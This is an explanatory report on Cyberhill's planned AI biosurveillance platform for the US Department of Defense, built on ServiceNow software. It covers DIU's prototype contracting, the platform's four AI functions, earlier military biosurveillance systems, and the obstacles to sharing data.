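# Cyberhill's AI biosurveillance platform for the Pentagon

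## What Cyberhill announced and what biosurveillance is

The Biosurveillance Information Platform (BIP) is software that Cyberhill Partners, a technology-services firm in Austin, Texas, is building for the US Department of Defense. Biosurveillance means gathering and interpreting data on disease and biological hazards so that people can act on them early. Cyberhill wants the platform to help military analysts notice biological threats and to give commanders a single picture of them. Most public information about the platform comes from Cyberhill Partners' *Cyberhill Develops AI-Enabled Biosurveillance Mission Applications for the Department of War* (2026), a June 30 press release. Since September 2025, the government has also used the name "Department of War" for the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon.

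The Pentagon is the customer, acting through its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which contracts with companies to adapt commercial technology for military use. The contract is a prototype agreement, which pays for a trial system outside most ordinary procurement rules. Cyberhill is building the system on software from ServiceNow, a company whose employee portal has 23 million users a month, according to Fortune (2026). ServiceNow supplies the general tools for building applications, routing work between people and running AI. Cyberhill adds the screens analysts will use, the AI functions for this mission, and what it calls "intelligence integrations", presumably connections to sources of intelligence.

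Cyberhill was still building the platform in June. Its release described a capability "being built" and AI functions "under development", so any report that it had completed the platform overstated its progress. The mistake is easy to make because the release also used the present tense, saying that the capability "consolidates workflows". Webull's July investor summary, *ServiceNow (NOW) Expands AI Reach With Hexnode Accenture And Cyberhill Deals* (2026), correctly says that Cyberhill "is building" the platform and describes a production contract as something for shareholders to watch for.

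### The four AI functions

Cyberhill named four functions, with very little detail on any of them:

- Translation and enrichment of open-source signals. An open-source signal is a publicly available report, such as a news story or a health ministry notice, that may point to an outbreak. Enrichment usually means attaching details such as the place, the date and the number of people ill.
- Automated disease classification. This probably means sorting reports by the disease they describe, though the phrase would also fit sorting patients' records or laboratory results.
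- Epidemiological modelling, to estimate where an outbreak is heading and to plan countermeasures.
- AI-generated intelligence products, meaning drafted reports. Cyberhill promises that these will keep their traceability, so that a reader can follow each statement back to the data it rests on.

An invented example shows how the four functions might fit together. A local newspaper in Indonesia reports that nineteen workers at a poultry farm have fever and a cough. The first function translates the story into English and tags it with the district, the date and the number of sick workers. The second files it as suspected avian influenza. The third estimates how many people might fall ill over the next month, including in a port where US ships call, and the fourth drafts a paragraph for the commander. If the translation turns nineteen into nine, the model starts from the wrong number, and the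 commander reads a well-written paragraph about a smaller outbreak than the real one. An analyst who can click from "nine" back to the newspaper story might catch the error. Without that link, the analyst has to trust the paragraph or redo the work, so traceability may be the most valuable promise in the release.

Language models routinely translate and draft text. They are AI systems that learn to predict what comes next from a very large body of text, and they can also classify and summarise. The Pentagon chose a government version of one such model, Google's Gemini, for roughly three million employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). Language models can write fluent sentences that are false. Cyberhill has not said that its platform uses a language model, though in 2026 it is hard to see how else it would draft reports.

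### What biosurveillance is

The Pentagon's official definition of biosurveillance covers collecting, combining, interpreting and passing on information about threats to the health of people, animals or plants. Animals are included partly because many human infections start in them. The information is meant to provide early warning, an understanding of the health side of an incident, and better decisions. The definition comes from a White House strategy of July 2012, which the Pentagon adopted in the Department of Defense's *Interim Guidance for Implementing the National Strategy for Biosurveillance* (2013).

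The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, describes early warning as monitoring data from laboratories, clinics and the environment for signs of a pathogen. It uses "situational awareness" to mean interpreting an event in context, so that officials and military personnel can decide where to send resources and which measures to take. A system could be good at early warning but poor at situational awareness. Cyberhill promises both, since it wants analysts and commanders to "detect, characterize, and respond to" threats in the same place.

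Surveillance also comes in two main kinds, which use different data. The older kind, called indicator-based surveillance, relies on routine counts. Clinics and laboratories report how many people have a given disease or set of symptoms, and analysts compare the count with what they would expect for that time and place.

Suppose the clinics on one base see an average of 12 people a week with vomiting and diarrhoea. If the visits are independent of one another, chance alone typically moves that number by about 3.5 in either direction (the square root of 12). A week with 25 visits is almost four times that far above the average. Chance would produce a count that high less than once in a thousand weeks, so someone should look for a cause, such as food from the base kitchen. But if analysts run the same test on 3,000 counts each week, such as ten sets of symptoms at 300 bases, they can expect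 about two false alarms a week.

The Pentagon has extensive data for biosurveillance. The Defense Health Agency's *Health Surveillance Fighting against infectious disease and other threats* (2025) describes a database with billions of records on service members and other military health system patients, including records of hospital stays, clinic visits, laboratory tests and immunisations. Military epidemiologists also watch for clusters of symptoms, which can reveal an outbreak before a laboratory confirms a diagnosis. Their main tool for this practice, called syndromic surveillance, is ESSENCE, a system that searches the records of millions of medical visits.

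Case counts include only people who fall ill, go to a clinic and have that clinic report to the right database. An outbreak in a town with no US clinic does not appear in the Pentagon's own counts until a soldier catches the disease. Even then, one case of a rare and severe disease barely changes a weekly total.

The other kind, event-based surveillance, searches news stories, official notices and similar reports for unusual events. It needs no baseline, so a single article about three veterinarians in the same district dying of an unexplained fever is worth investigating. It can reach places where the United States has no doctors and no data agreement. The results are noisy because journalists report rumours, copy one another and lose interest. A jump in the number of stories may reflect more attention from journalists rather than more sick people.

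One Pentagon office already does both kinds of biosurveillance. According to the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division's *Integrated Biosurveillance*, epidemiologists in the division's biosurveillance branch scan open sources for possible threats and run indicator-based and syndromic surveillance of military patients.

### Why armed forces need both

A sick unit cannot deploy. Commanders can see the current health of their force from military clinic counts, but open sources are often their only early evidence about health in the country the force is about to enter. An outbreak can also be an attack. *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats* (Vincent, 2026) reports that former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wrote in the foreword to the Army's 2026 biodefense strategy that adversaries see biological agents as tools to "paralyze our mobilization and deployment".

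In the first days of an outbreak, nobody may know whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, because twenty people with fever look much the same in a clinic's records whatever the cause. Clues to the cause tend to lie in the circumstances, such as a disease appearing far outside its usual range or patients all falling ill within hours of each other. It therefore makes little sense to run separate warning systems for natural outbreaks and biological attacks. Juan Ubiera, chief of the biosurveillance branch, takes this view in the Military Health System's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), describing a search for unusual patterns across people, animals, plants and the environment that covers both natural and artificial dangers.

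The Pentagon already does biosurveillance, which makes it harder to say what Cyberhill's platform would add. The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division's *AFHSD Annual Report 2024* (2026) describes the division as the department's "central entity for global health surveillance". Its biosurveillance branch calls itself a "One-Stop Shop" and runs the Health Surveillance Explorer, an interactive web map that shows commanders outbreaks around the world in near real time. Cyberhill says the work has been "spread across disconnected tools". Andrew Weber, then the assistant secretary in charge of biological defence programmes, made much the same complaint fourteen years earlier. He told Pellerin, in *DOD Has Running Start on Biosurveillance Strategy* (2012), that the department's efforts had been "a little bit siloed".

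The problem may have survived more than a decade of attempts to fix it, as problems in large organisations often do. But nearly every vendor of such software offers to replace scattered tools with a single picture, and Cyberhill has not named the tools it would replace or explained what its platform would do that the Explorer does not.

### Cyberhill as a company

Cyberhill is a small private firm, and public sources differ somewhat on its age, size and experience. Its profile on Clutch, a directory of service companies, lists a founding year of 2017, a staff of 50 to 249, and offices in Austin, Denver and Reston, Virginia. Built In's *Cyberhill Partners Company Growth, Stability & Outlook* (2026) lists a founding year of 2016 and 30 employees. In the June release, the company claimed "over a decade" of AI experience with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, while the Clutch profile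 lists "7+ years". A firm founded in 2016 or 2017 could hardly have over a decade of experience unless it counted work its staff did before they joined.

Cyberhill, led by its founder and chief executive, Rob Buller, installs and adapts software for large organisations. In April 2026 Cyberhill Partners (2026) announced an investment of up to $11 million from Baleon Capital to expand a line of pre-built AI systems that it says customers can have running within weeks. The company reports more than 1,000 software projects, but that figure covers business software in general and is not evidence of skill with outbreaks. On Clutch it lists data scientists, semantic engineers and ontologists (specialists in how categories of data relate to one another) but does not mention epidemiologists. It may have hired some since, or it may be relying on the Pentagon's. Better evidence in its favour is that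 DIU picked it, with two partner firms, from 78 applicants in 2025.

### What Cyberhill left out

Cyberhill disclosed few of the details needed to judge the platform. It gave no contract value or delivery date. It did not name the AI models, so nobody outside the project can look up how well they translate a language such as Amharic or how often they generate false information. It named no data sources, mentioning only open-source signals in general. It also did not state the classification level, which matters because a platform on a secret network can take in secret intelligence, but fewer doctors and allies will be able to see the results. Cyberhill described the users only as analysts and commanders, without naming an office or a command.

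Cyberhill published no test results. In its release on the 2025 award, Cyberhill Partners (2025) wrote that the prototype would be evaluated in "simulated threat environments", but fifteen months later the company did not mention whether that had happened. It also did not mention data.world and KUNGFU.AI, which ExecutiveGov (2025) named as its partners at the time of the award. They may still be on the project, or ServiceNow's software may have taken over part of their role.

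Some of these omissions are normal, since a military customer has good reason to keep its data sources secret and announcements like this are advertising. But an enemy seems unlikely to learn much from a delivery date or a summary of test scores.

Searches by name found no further statement about the platform from Cyberhill or ServiceNow between July and early December 2026. The one possible mention from the Pentagon's side is in slides dated August 4, *Visualizing Medical Threat Surveillance* (Calder, Tenney and colleagues, 2026), which describe how military public-health staff test sewage for viruses. The slides list "BIP" among existing platforms and pipelines, and show it again as one of two tools for analysing the laboratory results, but never spell out the abbreviation. Given the subject, BIP is probably Cyberhill's platform. If so, the slides identify one data source and one group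 of users that the company did not. They are weak evidence that the software was running by then, five weeks after Cyberhill had called its AI functions unfinished, because a project can be listed long before anyone relies on it.

The other statement came in October, when Army officials discussed their new biodefense strategy with reporters. Lt. Col. David Kingery, who led work on the strategy, told Vincent about an effort to combine many streams of data and use AI for "predictive analysis", with a person always involved in the analysis. Vincent's report does not mention Cyberhill, and Kingery may have been describing a different effort.

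## What the Pentagon asked for and how it is buying it

DIU began looking for this platform about two years before Cyberhill announced it. In a public call that closed on June 7, 2024, it asked companies for cloud software that would use AI to help the Pentagon's biosurveillance analysts answer questions and anticipate threats. The software would also keep every level of command informed. Executive Gov reported that DIU expected to sign several agreements and preferred companies that had developed software at the Top Secret level. This preference is the best public clue that Cyberhill's platform may handle secret intelligence.

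Petersen (2026), in *Defense Department Issues CSO for AI-Powered Biosurveillance Data Analysis Platform*, describes the same call, with the same June 7 deadline, but the article is dated July 20, 2026, sixteen months after DIU chose the winners. Petersen almost certainly wrote it in spring 2024, because the next story in the site's sequence is about a National AI Research Resource pilot that began in January 2024.

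Seventy-eight companies applied. On March 25, 2025, DIU announced awards to five of them, in three groups. Smith (2025), in *Five Companies Win DIU Contract to Enhance DOD Biosurveillance*, gives each group's task:

- Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defence and intelligence contractor, would fit biosurveillance technologies into the Pentagon's operational systems.
- Bana Solutions would supply a system for taking in data and displaying the results.
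- Cyberhill, data.world (which ServiceNow has since bought) and KUNGFU.AI would supply secure software, AI analysis and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things such as a disease, a district and a hospital.

DIU gave the companies 12 to 24 months to build and refine their prototypes, so that period ends between March 2026 and March 2027. Cyberhill described its platform as unfinished in June 2026, which was still within the time allowed.

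The three groups may be only partly rivals. Booz Allen's task appears to be connecting other companies' products to military systems. Bana's task overlaps much more with Cyberhill's, since both involve collecting data and showing it to analysts. No public report has turned up on what became of Booz Allen's or Bana's prototype, and Cyberhill's June announcement shows only that its own project was active. DIU may have dropped the other two, all three may still be running, or Booz Allen may end up installing what Cyberhill builds.

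### What the biosurveillance programme wanted

Cyberhill's agreement with DIU is not public. The fullest public description of what the Pentagon wanted comes from a separate contest, with $300,000 in prizes, that DIU ran with Japan's defence ministry in the winter of 2024–25. The details are on a web page, *U.S.-Japan Global Innovation Challenge*, from the National Security Innovation Network (2025), a Pentagon programme under DIU. The page lists six finalists for the biological half, including the disease-forecasting firm Airfinity and the Japanese AI company Sakana AI, but none of the five companies from the March awards. PHC Global (2025), another finalist, announced in April that it had won.

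The contest page is still good evidence of what DIU wanted in 2024, because DIU seems to have reused the text of its earlier call. The page shares several phrases with Executive Gov's summary of that call, including "cloud-based information technology capability". It also tells companies to expect "multiple agreement awards", which makes little sense for a prize. In answers published by the National Security Innovation Network, DIU told contestants who asked about contracts that the prize didn't include any.

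The page describes the system as "not intended to be an early warning algorithm". DIU wanted software that analysts would use to produce the warning themselves. In the invented example of the Indonesian poultry farm, the platform would bring together the newspaper story, any notice from the health ministry and whatever the military knew about the district. An analyst would then decide whether nineteen sick workers justified a warning. Even an excellent platform could fail if the Pentagon had too few analysts to review the information it collected. A useful evaluation would compare analysts who have the platform with analysts who do not, rather than count its alarms.

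In Cyberhill Partners' March 2025 release, Ian Watson, then the Pentagon official in charge of chemical and biological defence, sounded more ambitious, predicting that AI would make biosurveillance "predictive and responsive". The two statements are compatible if the software makes forecasts and people decide how to respond. DIU was also paying for automatic warning elsewhere. PHC Global (2025) announced in January that DIU had selected it to help build an early warning system using wastewater from US military sites.

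The table below turns DIU's description into a checklist and compares it with Cyberhill's June 2026 announcement. The checklist covers what the programme wanted, which may differ from what Cyberhill's agreement requires.

| What the programme wanted | What that means in practice | What Cyberhill announced |
|---|---|---|
| Take in data from many agencies and foreign partners, and adapt as sources change | Analysts can add a new country's health reports without months of programming | Promised "intelligence integrations" but named no sources |
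| Find anomalies in incoming data | The software points out counts or reports that look unusual | Named no function for this |
| Connect data by place and time | A news story and a clinic's records from the same district appear together | Promised "a unified picture" without details |
| Anticipate threats | Analysts can estimate where an outbreak is heading | Listed epidemiological modelling |
| Answer leaders' questions quickly, including unexpected ones | A commander can ask whether a port will be safe next week | Promised faster analysis and AI-drafted reports |
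| Exchange data with other military systems, including the Pentagon's project to link sensors and commanders across the services | Commanders see health threats alongside other threats | Did not mention this |
| Keep the design open and modular | The Pentagon can replace one part without rebuilding the rest | Did not mention this |
| Put data scientists and engineers on teams with biosurveillance experts | Someone can build a new analysis when a new disease appears | Did not mention this |

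The platform may have features that are missing from the last column, because the press release is short. The gap on anomalies is still a concern. Cyberhill says its platform will help users "detect" threats, but none of its four AI functions is clearly meant to spot anything unusual. Translating news stories and sorting them by disease makes them easier to read, but someone still has to notice the important ones. Openness is also a concern, because the Pentagon could find ServiceNow hard to replace once analysts rely on its software every day.

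DIU's list sets no performance targets, such as how quickly the system should process a report, how many outbreaks analysts should catch or how many false alarms they can tolerate. When a contestant asked whether false alarms or missed threats mattered more, DIU answered that it depended on the context. That answer is reasonable for a contest open to many kinds of technology, but outsiders can't use it to judge a particular system. Cyberhill's agreement may contain specific targets.

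Traceability is also missing from the list, although Cyberhill promises it. DIU did ask for "explainable metrics" in the other half of the contest, which was about disinformation. The omission is probably a drafting oversight, since it would be odd for the Pentagon to care more about explaining why a video was judged fake than about explaining an outbreak warning.

### How a prototype agreement works

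A prototype agreement, legally called an "other transaction", is exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal contracts. The U.S. Code section *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* governs these agreements. A prototype can be a new use of commercial technology for defence, so Cyberhill's project can qualify even though ServiceNow already sells the underlying software.

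The process normally starts with a call like DIU's. The Pentagon must use competition "to the maximum extent practicable" when it chooses companies. DIU's call was a commercial solutions opening, in which an agency describes a problem and companies propose products that might solve it.

To sign an agreement, the Pentagon must meet one of four conditions:

- At least one "nontraditional" defence contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
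- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Even large companies can count as nontraditional contractors. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, lists Microsoft and AstraZeneca among them. Cyberhill could probably qualify as a small business, if not as a nontraditional contractor. Booz Allen, an established Pentagon supplier, presumably needed a nontraditional partner or one of the other exceptions.

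GAO can inspect the companies' records for agreements above $5 million, with some legal exceptions. DIU's director must justify in writing any agreement above $100 million, and DIU must also notify Congress in advance of any above $500 million. Cyberhill's agreement is probably well below $100 million, given the company's size.

The company then builds the prototype and the Pentagon tries it out. The law does not prescribe a test or define "successfully completed", the phrase on which the next step depends, so the terms of each agreement and the Pentagon's own guidance matter a great deal. If an agreement sets an easy test, a prototype could meet the legal requirement while commanders learn very little about whether the software works.

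If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and decides that its prototype has succeeded, it can award the company a production contract without another competition, even if the original call never mentioned production. It can use another flexible agreement or a standard contract. If it expects to pay more than $100 million under another flexible agreement, a senior official must justify the award in writing and notify Congress.

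The 2024 contest could therefore be the only one Cyberhill has to win. In that contest, DIU compared proposals, before the companies had built their prototypes. A production award would be better evidence for the platform if DIU first compared Cyberhill's working software with Bana's, but the law does not require this. The Pentagon can also decline to buy anything. DIU told the US-Japan contestants that moving from prototype to production depends on finding a military office that wants the product and can pay for it.

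In *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, Kwastel and Murphy (2026) propose that Congress let the Pentagon use other transaction agreements to buy finished commercial products without first trying a prototype. The law still required a prototype in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*. The proposal makes sense for software that already does the job in ordinary businesses, but it is less attractive for biosurveillance, where few businesses have the same problem and the prototype trial may be the only time anyone checks whether the system helps.

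### The case for speed and the auditors' criticisms

The main argument for prototype agreements is speed. One official told GAO that proposals typically arrived one to two months after a call, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. Army officials said internal reviews were at least two months shorter. The government and the company can also negotiate almost every term and change the work as they learn. In one case, officials adapted a cloud system to the needs of several Pentagon offices, which they believed a standard contract would have prevented. Cyberhill could benefit from the same flexibility because its platform has to serve both analysts and commanders, and because AI models have changed a great deal since 2024.

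These are officials' impressions, and nobody compared matched projects under the two kinds of contract. The Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always faster, because negotiating every term can take longer than using a standard form.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) advertises that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, but it announced these 291 days after the call closed. It may have signed the agreements somewhat earlier. The gap of nine and a half months is within the range in GAO's sample of 18 weapons programmes, which had waits of about one to 16 months. By December 2026, two and a half years after the deadline, there was no public sign of a finished platform.

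The government has nevertheless pushed for wider use of these agreements. In March 2025, less than three weeks before DIU announced the biosurveillance awards, the defence secretary made them the default for projects on the Pentagon's special track for buying software. In April, an executive order directed the department to prefer them more generally. But GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), a market analysis from December, found "no real increase" in spending or use.

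Spending had already grown about tenfold before those orders. According to GAO, the Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. Over $16 billion of the 2024 total went to prototypes and about $2 billion to production.

GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many prototypes had led to purchases. It tracked production under flexible agreements but had no reliable system for tracking standard contracts that followed from prototypes. The department listed 48 such contracts in its fiscal year 2023 report to Congress, but GAO found that only seven were correctly identified. The Pentagon agreed to fix its tracking. For now, nobody can look up how often projects like Cyberhill's reach production, so investors who assume the prototype will probably lead to a large contract are guessing.

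Auditors also worry about cost and control. Standard contracts usually give the government more information about a company's costs and the right to end the deal on its own terms, while some flexible agreements let the company withdraw too. Ten of the 18 weapons programmes in GAO's sample began with prototype agreements but switched, or planned to switch, to standard contracts before production. Officials considered flexible agreements a better fit for commercial software than for complicated new weapons, so these concerns may matter less for Cyberhill.

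The most instructive case in the audit is the National Background Investigation Services, a software project that supports security checks on government staff and contractors. The Pentagon awarded a prototype agreement in 2018 and planned to have the system fully in place in 2019. Despite repeated delays, it awarded a production agreement in 2021 and had committed $324 million by April 2025. GAO had earlier found that the responsible agency lacked a reliable schedule or cost estimate. The type of agreement may not have caused these problems, since badly planned projects also fail under standard contracts. But the case shows that a production award for Cyberhill would be weak evidence that its platform works.

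### Earlier military systems

The Pentagon has tried to build a similar system before. In a 2012 briefing, *24 Month Diagnostics and Biosurveillance Challenge*, officials at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency complained that existing systems gave no early warning and that "we only learn about what happened after it is too late". The agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, proposed to fix this with a cloud service called the Biosurveillance Ecosystem.

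The Ecosystem closely resembled what DIU asked for twelve years later. It analysed social media, news, diagnostic tools and information from health organisations to predict threats to troops and civilians, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. Army Technology reported that it covered animal as well as human diseases and that the Department of Homeland Security's biosurveillance centre was a partner. ExecutiveGov reported that the agency worked on the prototype with Digital Infuzion, a biomedical software company, and used machine learning to detect changes in disease signals. Outside developers could add their own applications, and users could share data while restricting sensitive sets to particular people.

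The Global Biosurveillance Portal, which had a simpler purpose, was a shared website for exchanging information about natural and deliberate biological events and coordinating the response. Such a site can give analysts fewer places to look, but only if the people who hold the information keep adding it. It is unclear how much analysts used the Portal or the Ecosystem, or what became of them. By 2024, DIU was asking for a system that would do much of the same work, which suggests that neither had succeeded.

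DIU's own earlier project, with the Dutch medical technology company Philips, instead tried to detect infection in individual service members, using watches and rings that recorded signs such as heart rate. Bryan Conroy and colleagues described the results in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2022. From June 2020 to April 2021, the system gave daily risk scores for COVID-19 to 9,381 Pentagon personnel, of whom 491 tested positive. When comparing an infected wearer with an uninfected one, it scored the infected person higher about 82% of the time. Infected wearers' scores rose an average of 2.3 days before they took a test.

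That result was promising, and the researchers could obtain it because they had a clear outcome to check, a positive or negative test. But infections were rare, with about one for every 1,220 days that somebody wore a device. If the system had raised a false alarm on 1% of healthy days, it would have produced about 12 false alarms for every real infection, even if it had caught them all. Missing data and slow transmission from the devices also limited the system's performance. Cyberhill's platform faces similar difficulties with less control over its data, since foreign newspapers have no duty to report an outbreak promptly or at all.

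The Pentagon may have needed more than better software. In September 2023, officials from the chemical and biological defence office and US Indo-Pacific Command held an exercise in Hawaii on combining biosurveillance data into one picture for everyone from soldiers to the theatre commander. They set out to find gaps in personnel and processes as well as technology, according to the Department of War. The exercise took place more than a decade after the Ecosystem briefing and nine months before DIU's call closed. If analysts lack time or agencies refuse to share their data, much of the problem could remain even if Cyberhill delivers everything DIU asked for.

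The Army is also making its own plans to use AI in biosurveillance. Lt. Col. David Kingery told Vincent that the Army must coordinate with the other services and the Pentagon so that their data systems work together. Without that coordination, Cyberhill's platform could become another of the disconnected tools it is supposed to replace.

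## How the platform is built and what data it needs

The platform is built on ServiceNow's software, which Cyberhill Partners calls the platform's "foundation". This software stores the data and controls who can see it. Cyberhill adds the screens, data connections and AI functions.

Thousands of organisations use ServiceNow, mostly for office work. CRN's *ServiceNow To Acquire Data.world For AI-driven Catalog, Governance Tech* (2025) describes it as a collection of ready-made business applications, a database, and tools for building applications with little or no programming. The software was not designed for biosurveillance, so Cyberhill has to add knowledge of disease, such as which symptoms together suggest anthrax rather than flu.

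Neither company has published the platform's design or listed the ServiceNow products it uses. The next example therefore shows how workflow software generally handles an alert, and Cyberhill's version may differ.

### Following one alert

A workflow platform turns each piece of work into a record with an owner, a status and a history. Many ServiceNow customers use these records for problems like broken laptops. An employee reports the fault, a rule sends the record to a technician, and it stays open until someone fixes the laptop. The invented newspaper story about nineteen sick workers at an Indonesian poultry farm could go through similar steps:

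1. The software opens a record with the place, the date, the number of people ill, the suspected disease and a link to the story.
2. A rule assigns the record to the analyst who covers Southeast Asia, with a deadline of four hours. If the analyst is away, the record passes to a colleague when the time runs out.
3. The analyst checks the original story, looks for other reports and asks the US Navy's medical laboratory in Singapore what it knows. The status changes to "awaiting reply", so a second analyst doesn't send the same question.
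4. A US ship is due at a nearby port in nine days, so the analyst escalates the record to the fleet's medical staff.
5. The laboratory learns that the workers have ordinary seasonal flu. The analyst notes the result and closes the record.

This improves on email and spreadsheets because supervisors can see which alerts are still waiting, and investigators can see a year later who made each decision and why.

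An employee whose laptop still doesn't work will complain if the support ticket is closed, but people on an Indonesian poultry farm won't tell the Pentagon that an analyst closed an outbreak alert too early. Workflow software makes it easy to measure how quickly people close records, and judging analysts by that speed would encourage them to dismiss alerts. One safeguard would be to reopen a random sample of closed alerts after a month and find out what happened.

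An outbreak of nineteen sick workers may also grow to sixty, and a story about a second farm may describe the same outbreak or a new one, so analysts need to merge records and sometimes split them again. ServiceNow's standard software for IT departments already lets staff attach many complaints to one underlying fault, and Cyberhill can build on that feature.

### Knowledge graphs and data.world

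In the example, the analyst had to know that a ship was coming. A knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, could make that connection automatically. Here is a small one, also invented:

| From | Link | To | Where the link comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story | describes | Nineteen sick workers | Translated text |
| Nineteen sick workers | may have | Avian influenza | AI classification, checked by an analyst |
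| Nineteen sick workers | live near | A farming town | Place name in the story |
| Farming town | is 40 km from | A port | Map |
| Port | expects in nine days | A US ship | Navy schedule |

A commander can ask which ships will come within 50 km of a suspected outbreak in the next two weeks. The software can answer by following the links between the newspaper story and the Navy's schedule, even though neither mentions both influenza and the ship. An ordinary database can do this too, but usually only if its designers planned for that kind of question. A graph makes it easier to add a new kind of link later, such as one between a farm and the base kitchen that buys its chickens.

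A wrong link can also cause errors in the warnings that depend on it. Many Indonesian villages share a name, and if the software picks the wrong one, it may place an outbreak on another island. A ship near that island then gets a false warning, while a ship near the actual outbreak gets none. Analysts need to see where each link came from and be able to correct it.

Data.world, one of Cyberhill's partners on the knowledge graph, sells a data catalogue. The catalogue lists an organisation's data sets and, according to KMWorld's *ServiceNow to acquire data.world, reinforcing its Workflow Data Fabric and AI Platform* (2025), adds "meaning, context" and relationships to them. In May 2025, six weeks after DIU announced the awards, ServiceNow (2025) said it had signed an agreement to buy data.world. Techzine's *ServiceNow acquires data.world to make data AI-ready* reported that ServiceNow would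 integrate data.world into its own platform once the deal closed.

The purchase may help explain why Cyberhill is building on ServiceNow, since it brought one of Cyberhill's partners under ServiceNow's control early in the prototype period. Neither company has publicly given this reason, and Cyberhill's June 2026 release doesn't mention data.world. Other plausible reasons are that ServiceNow already had approval to handle sensitive Pentagon data and had its own Knowledge Graph product, which Constellation Insights' *ServiceNow launches Workflow Data Network, acquires Data.world* (2025) lists among the connections to its data software. Jake McAndrew, Cyberhill's chief operating officer, gave a simpler explanation in the release, calling ServiceNow a foundation "our customers already trust".

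### Getting the data

The platform can only connect data it can obtain. The Army faces the same problem with its 2026 Biodefense Strategy, which replaces a 2021 version. The Army wants to combine environmental, clinical, logistics, chemical, biological and intelligence data, according to Vincent. Alison Tamasi, who heads an analysis division at the Army's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, told Vincent that the Army is looking "very heavily" at using AI to integrate and sort the data. AI can help sort the data, but the Army still needs permission to use it.

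Even public reports can come with restrictions. A publisher's licence may forbid the Pentagon from copying a news story that anyone can read online into a database, translating it and sending it to allies. Similarly, laboratories share the genetic sequences of influenza viruses and coronaviruses through a database called GISAID, whose users agree not to pass the data to people who haven't registered. The platform could store a link and a short summary instead of the full text, but if a local newspaper later deleted its story, nobody could check the original.

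Clinical records are harder to share because they concern identifiable patients. The main US health privacy rule, issued under the 1996 law HIPAA, lets clinics share records with public health authorities. It also lets them give commanders some information about whether service members are fit for duty. Neither exception lets every analyst or commander browse patient files.

One of the standard methods for making records anonymous under HIPAA's Privacy Rule removes names, all dates more precise than the year, and most locations smaller than a state. An analyst could hardly detect an outbreak with what remains. The rule also allows a "limited data set", which would suit the platform much better because it can keep dates and towns if the recipient signs an agreement on how it will use the data.

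Even a simple count can reveal who is sick. If a commander's screen shows one case of hepatitis in a unit of 30 people, the commander may be able to guess who has it. Health agencies often hide counts below a threshold such as five, but that would also hide the first few cases of a rare disease, which analysts most need to see. A sensible design would show exact numbers only to a small group of epidemiologists.

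Environmental samples raise fewer privacy problems but come in many forms. *Innovation, biosurveillance enhance force health protection during Justified Accord 2026* (Birk, 2026) describes an Army entomologist in Kenya dragging a white cloth through vegetation to collect ticks. To compare infection rates between places, the platform needs the number of ticks tested as well as the number infected. If two teams each report three infected ticks, but one tested 30 and the other 3,000, the infection rates are 10% and 0.1%. The two places would look equally dangerous if the platform recorded only the infected ticks.

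The Army plans to collect more of this data with portable genetic sequencers. According to Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it*, the kits are no bigger than a computer printer and work with a laptop that isn't connected to the cloud. They can give results in about a day, while a sample sent back to the United States takes weeks. Junior soldiers without a microbiology degree can run them, although dust and animal tissue make field samples harder to analyse than a clean cheek swab. The offline design is useful in a war zone, but results won't reach Cyberhill's platform until someone sends them.

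These plans may take years to produce much data. The Army aims to be able to fight in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035. Al Mauroni, who writes a newsletter on weapons of mass destruction, is sceptical that this will happen. In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (2026), he mocks the idea that Army leaders will suddenly decide biological threats deserve significant time and money. If he is right, the platform will have to rely more on news stories and clinics.

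The data may arrive in formats that don't match. An American clinic would write April 5, 2026 as 04/05/2026, which a Kenyan clinic would read as May 4. A platform that mixed up the two formats could reverse the order in which two towns had outbreaks. Genetic data is even harder to combine. DVIDS reported that more than 15 organisations in the military's infection surveillance network met with other federal agencies to discuss how to make their sequencing data compatible.

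A recent Army project shows how long it can take to connect one data source. In April 2025, soldiers reported problems running BATDOK-J, an app medics use to record the care they give, on the Army's tactical network. By September, the Army had sent live data from the app through a division's server into the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data for commanders. *The Army Medical Enterprise*, a U.S. Army publication, calls this "a short five months", and it may well be quick by military standards. But this was one app, and the Army had authority over the people at both ends. Cyberhill may have to connect dozens of sources, including foreign health ministries that have no obligation to help.

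Agreements between organisations can matter as much as software. The Department of War reported that during one recent outbreak, a partnership let the military's biological detection specialists obtain genetic data faster, and they added it to a database for others to use. People can also combine data for a short period without a new platform. DVIDS's *DHA GEIS strengthens biosurveillance, force health protection during African Lion 26* (2026) reports that several military laboratories gave commanders risk assessments, test results and real-time reports during the African Lion exercise in Morocco in spring 2026. But planners knew the place and dates of that exercise in advance, while Cyberhill's platform would need to do similar work all year, including in places where nobody expected an outbreak.

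ServiceNow's Workflow Data Fabric has a "zero copy" feature that lets an application use data without making its own copy. With it, the Defense Health Agency could keep patient records in its own database while Cyberhill's platform retrieved only the data it needed. This would leave fewer copies for someone to steal. But the original data can change. If a clinic later corrects a count of nineteen cases to twelve, an analyst checking last week's report will find a number that doesn't match. The platform would need to save the figures behind each report, at least for a while.

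Using intelligence raises the problem of classification. A satellite image of a crowded hospital might be secret because of what it reveals about the satellite. Sometimes the connection between two facts is more sensitive than either fact alone. In the graph above, everything about the farm comes from public sources, but the link between the port and the ship could reveal a secret deployment. If the platform can't store that link, it can still report an outbreak near the port, but it can't show the commander which ship is in danger.

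### What data ServiceNow can hold

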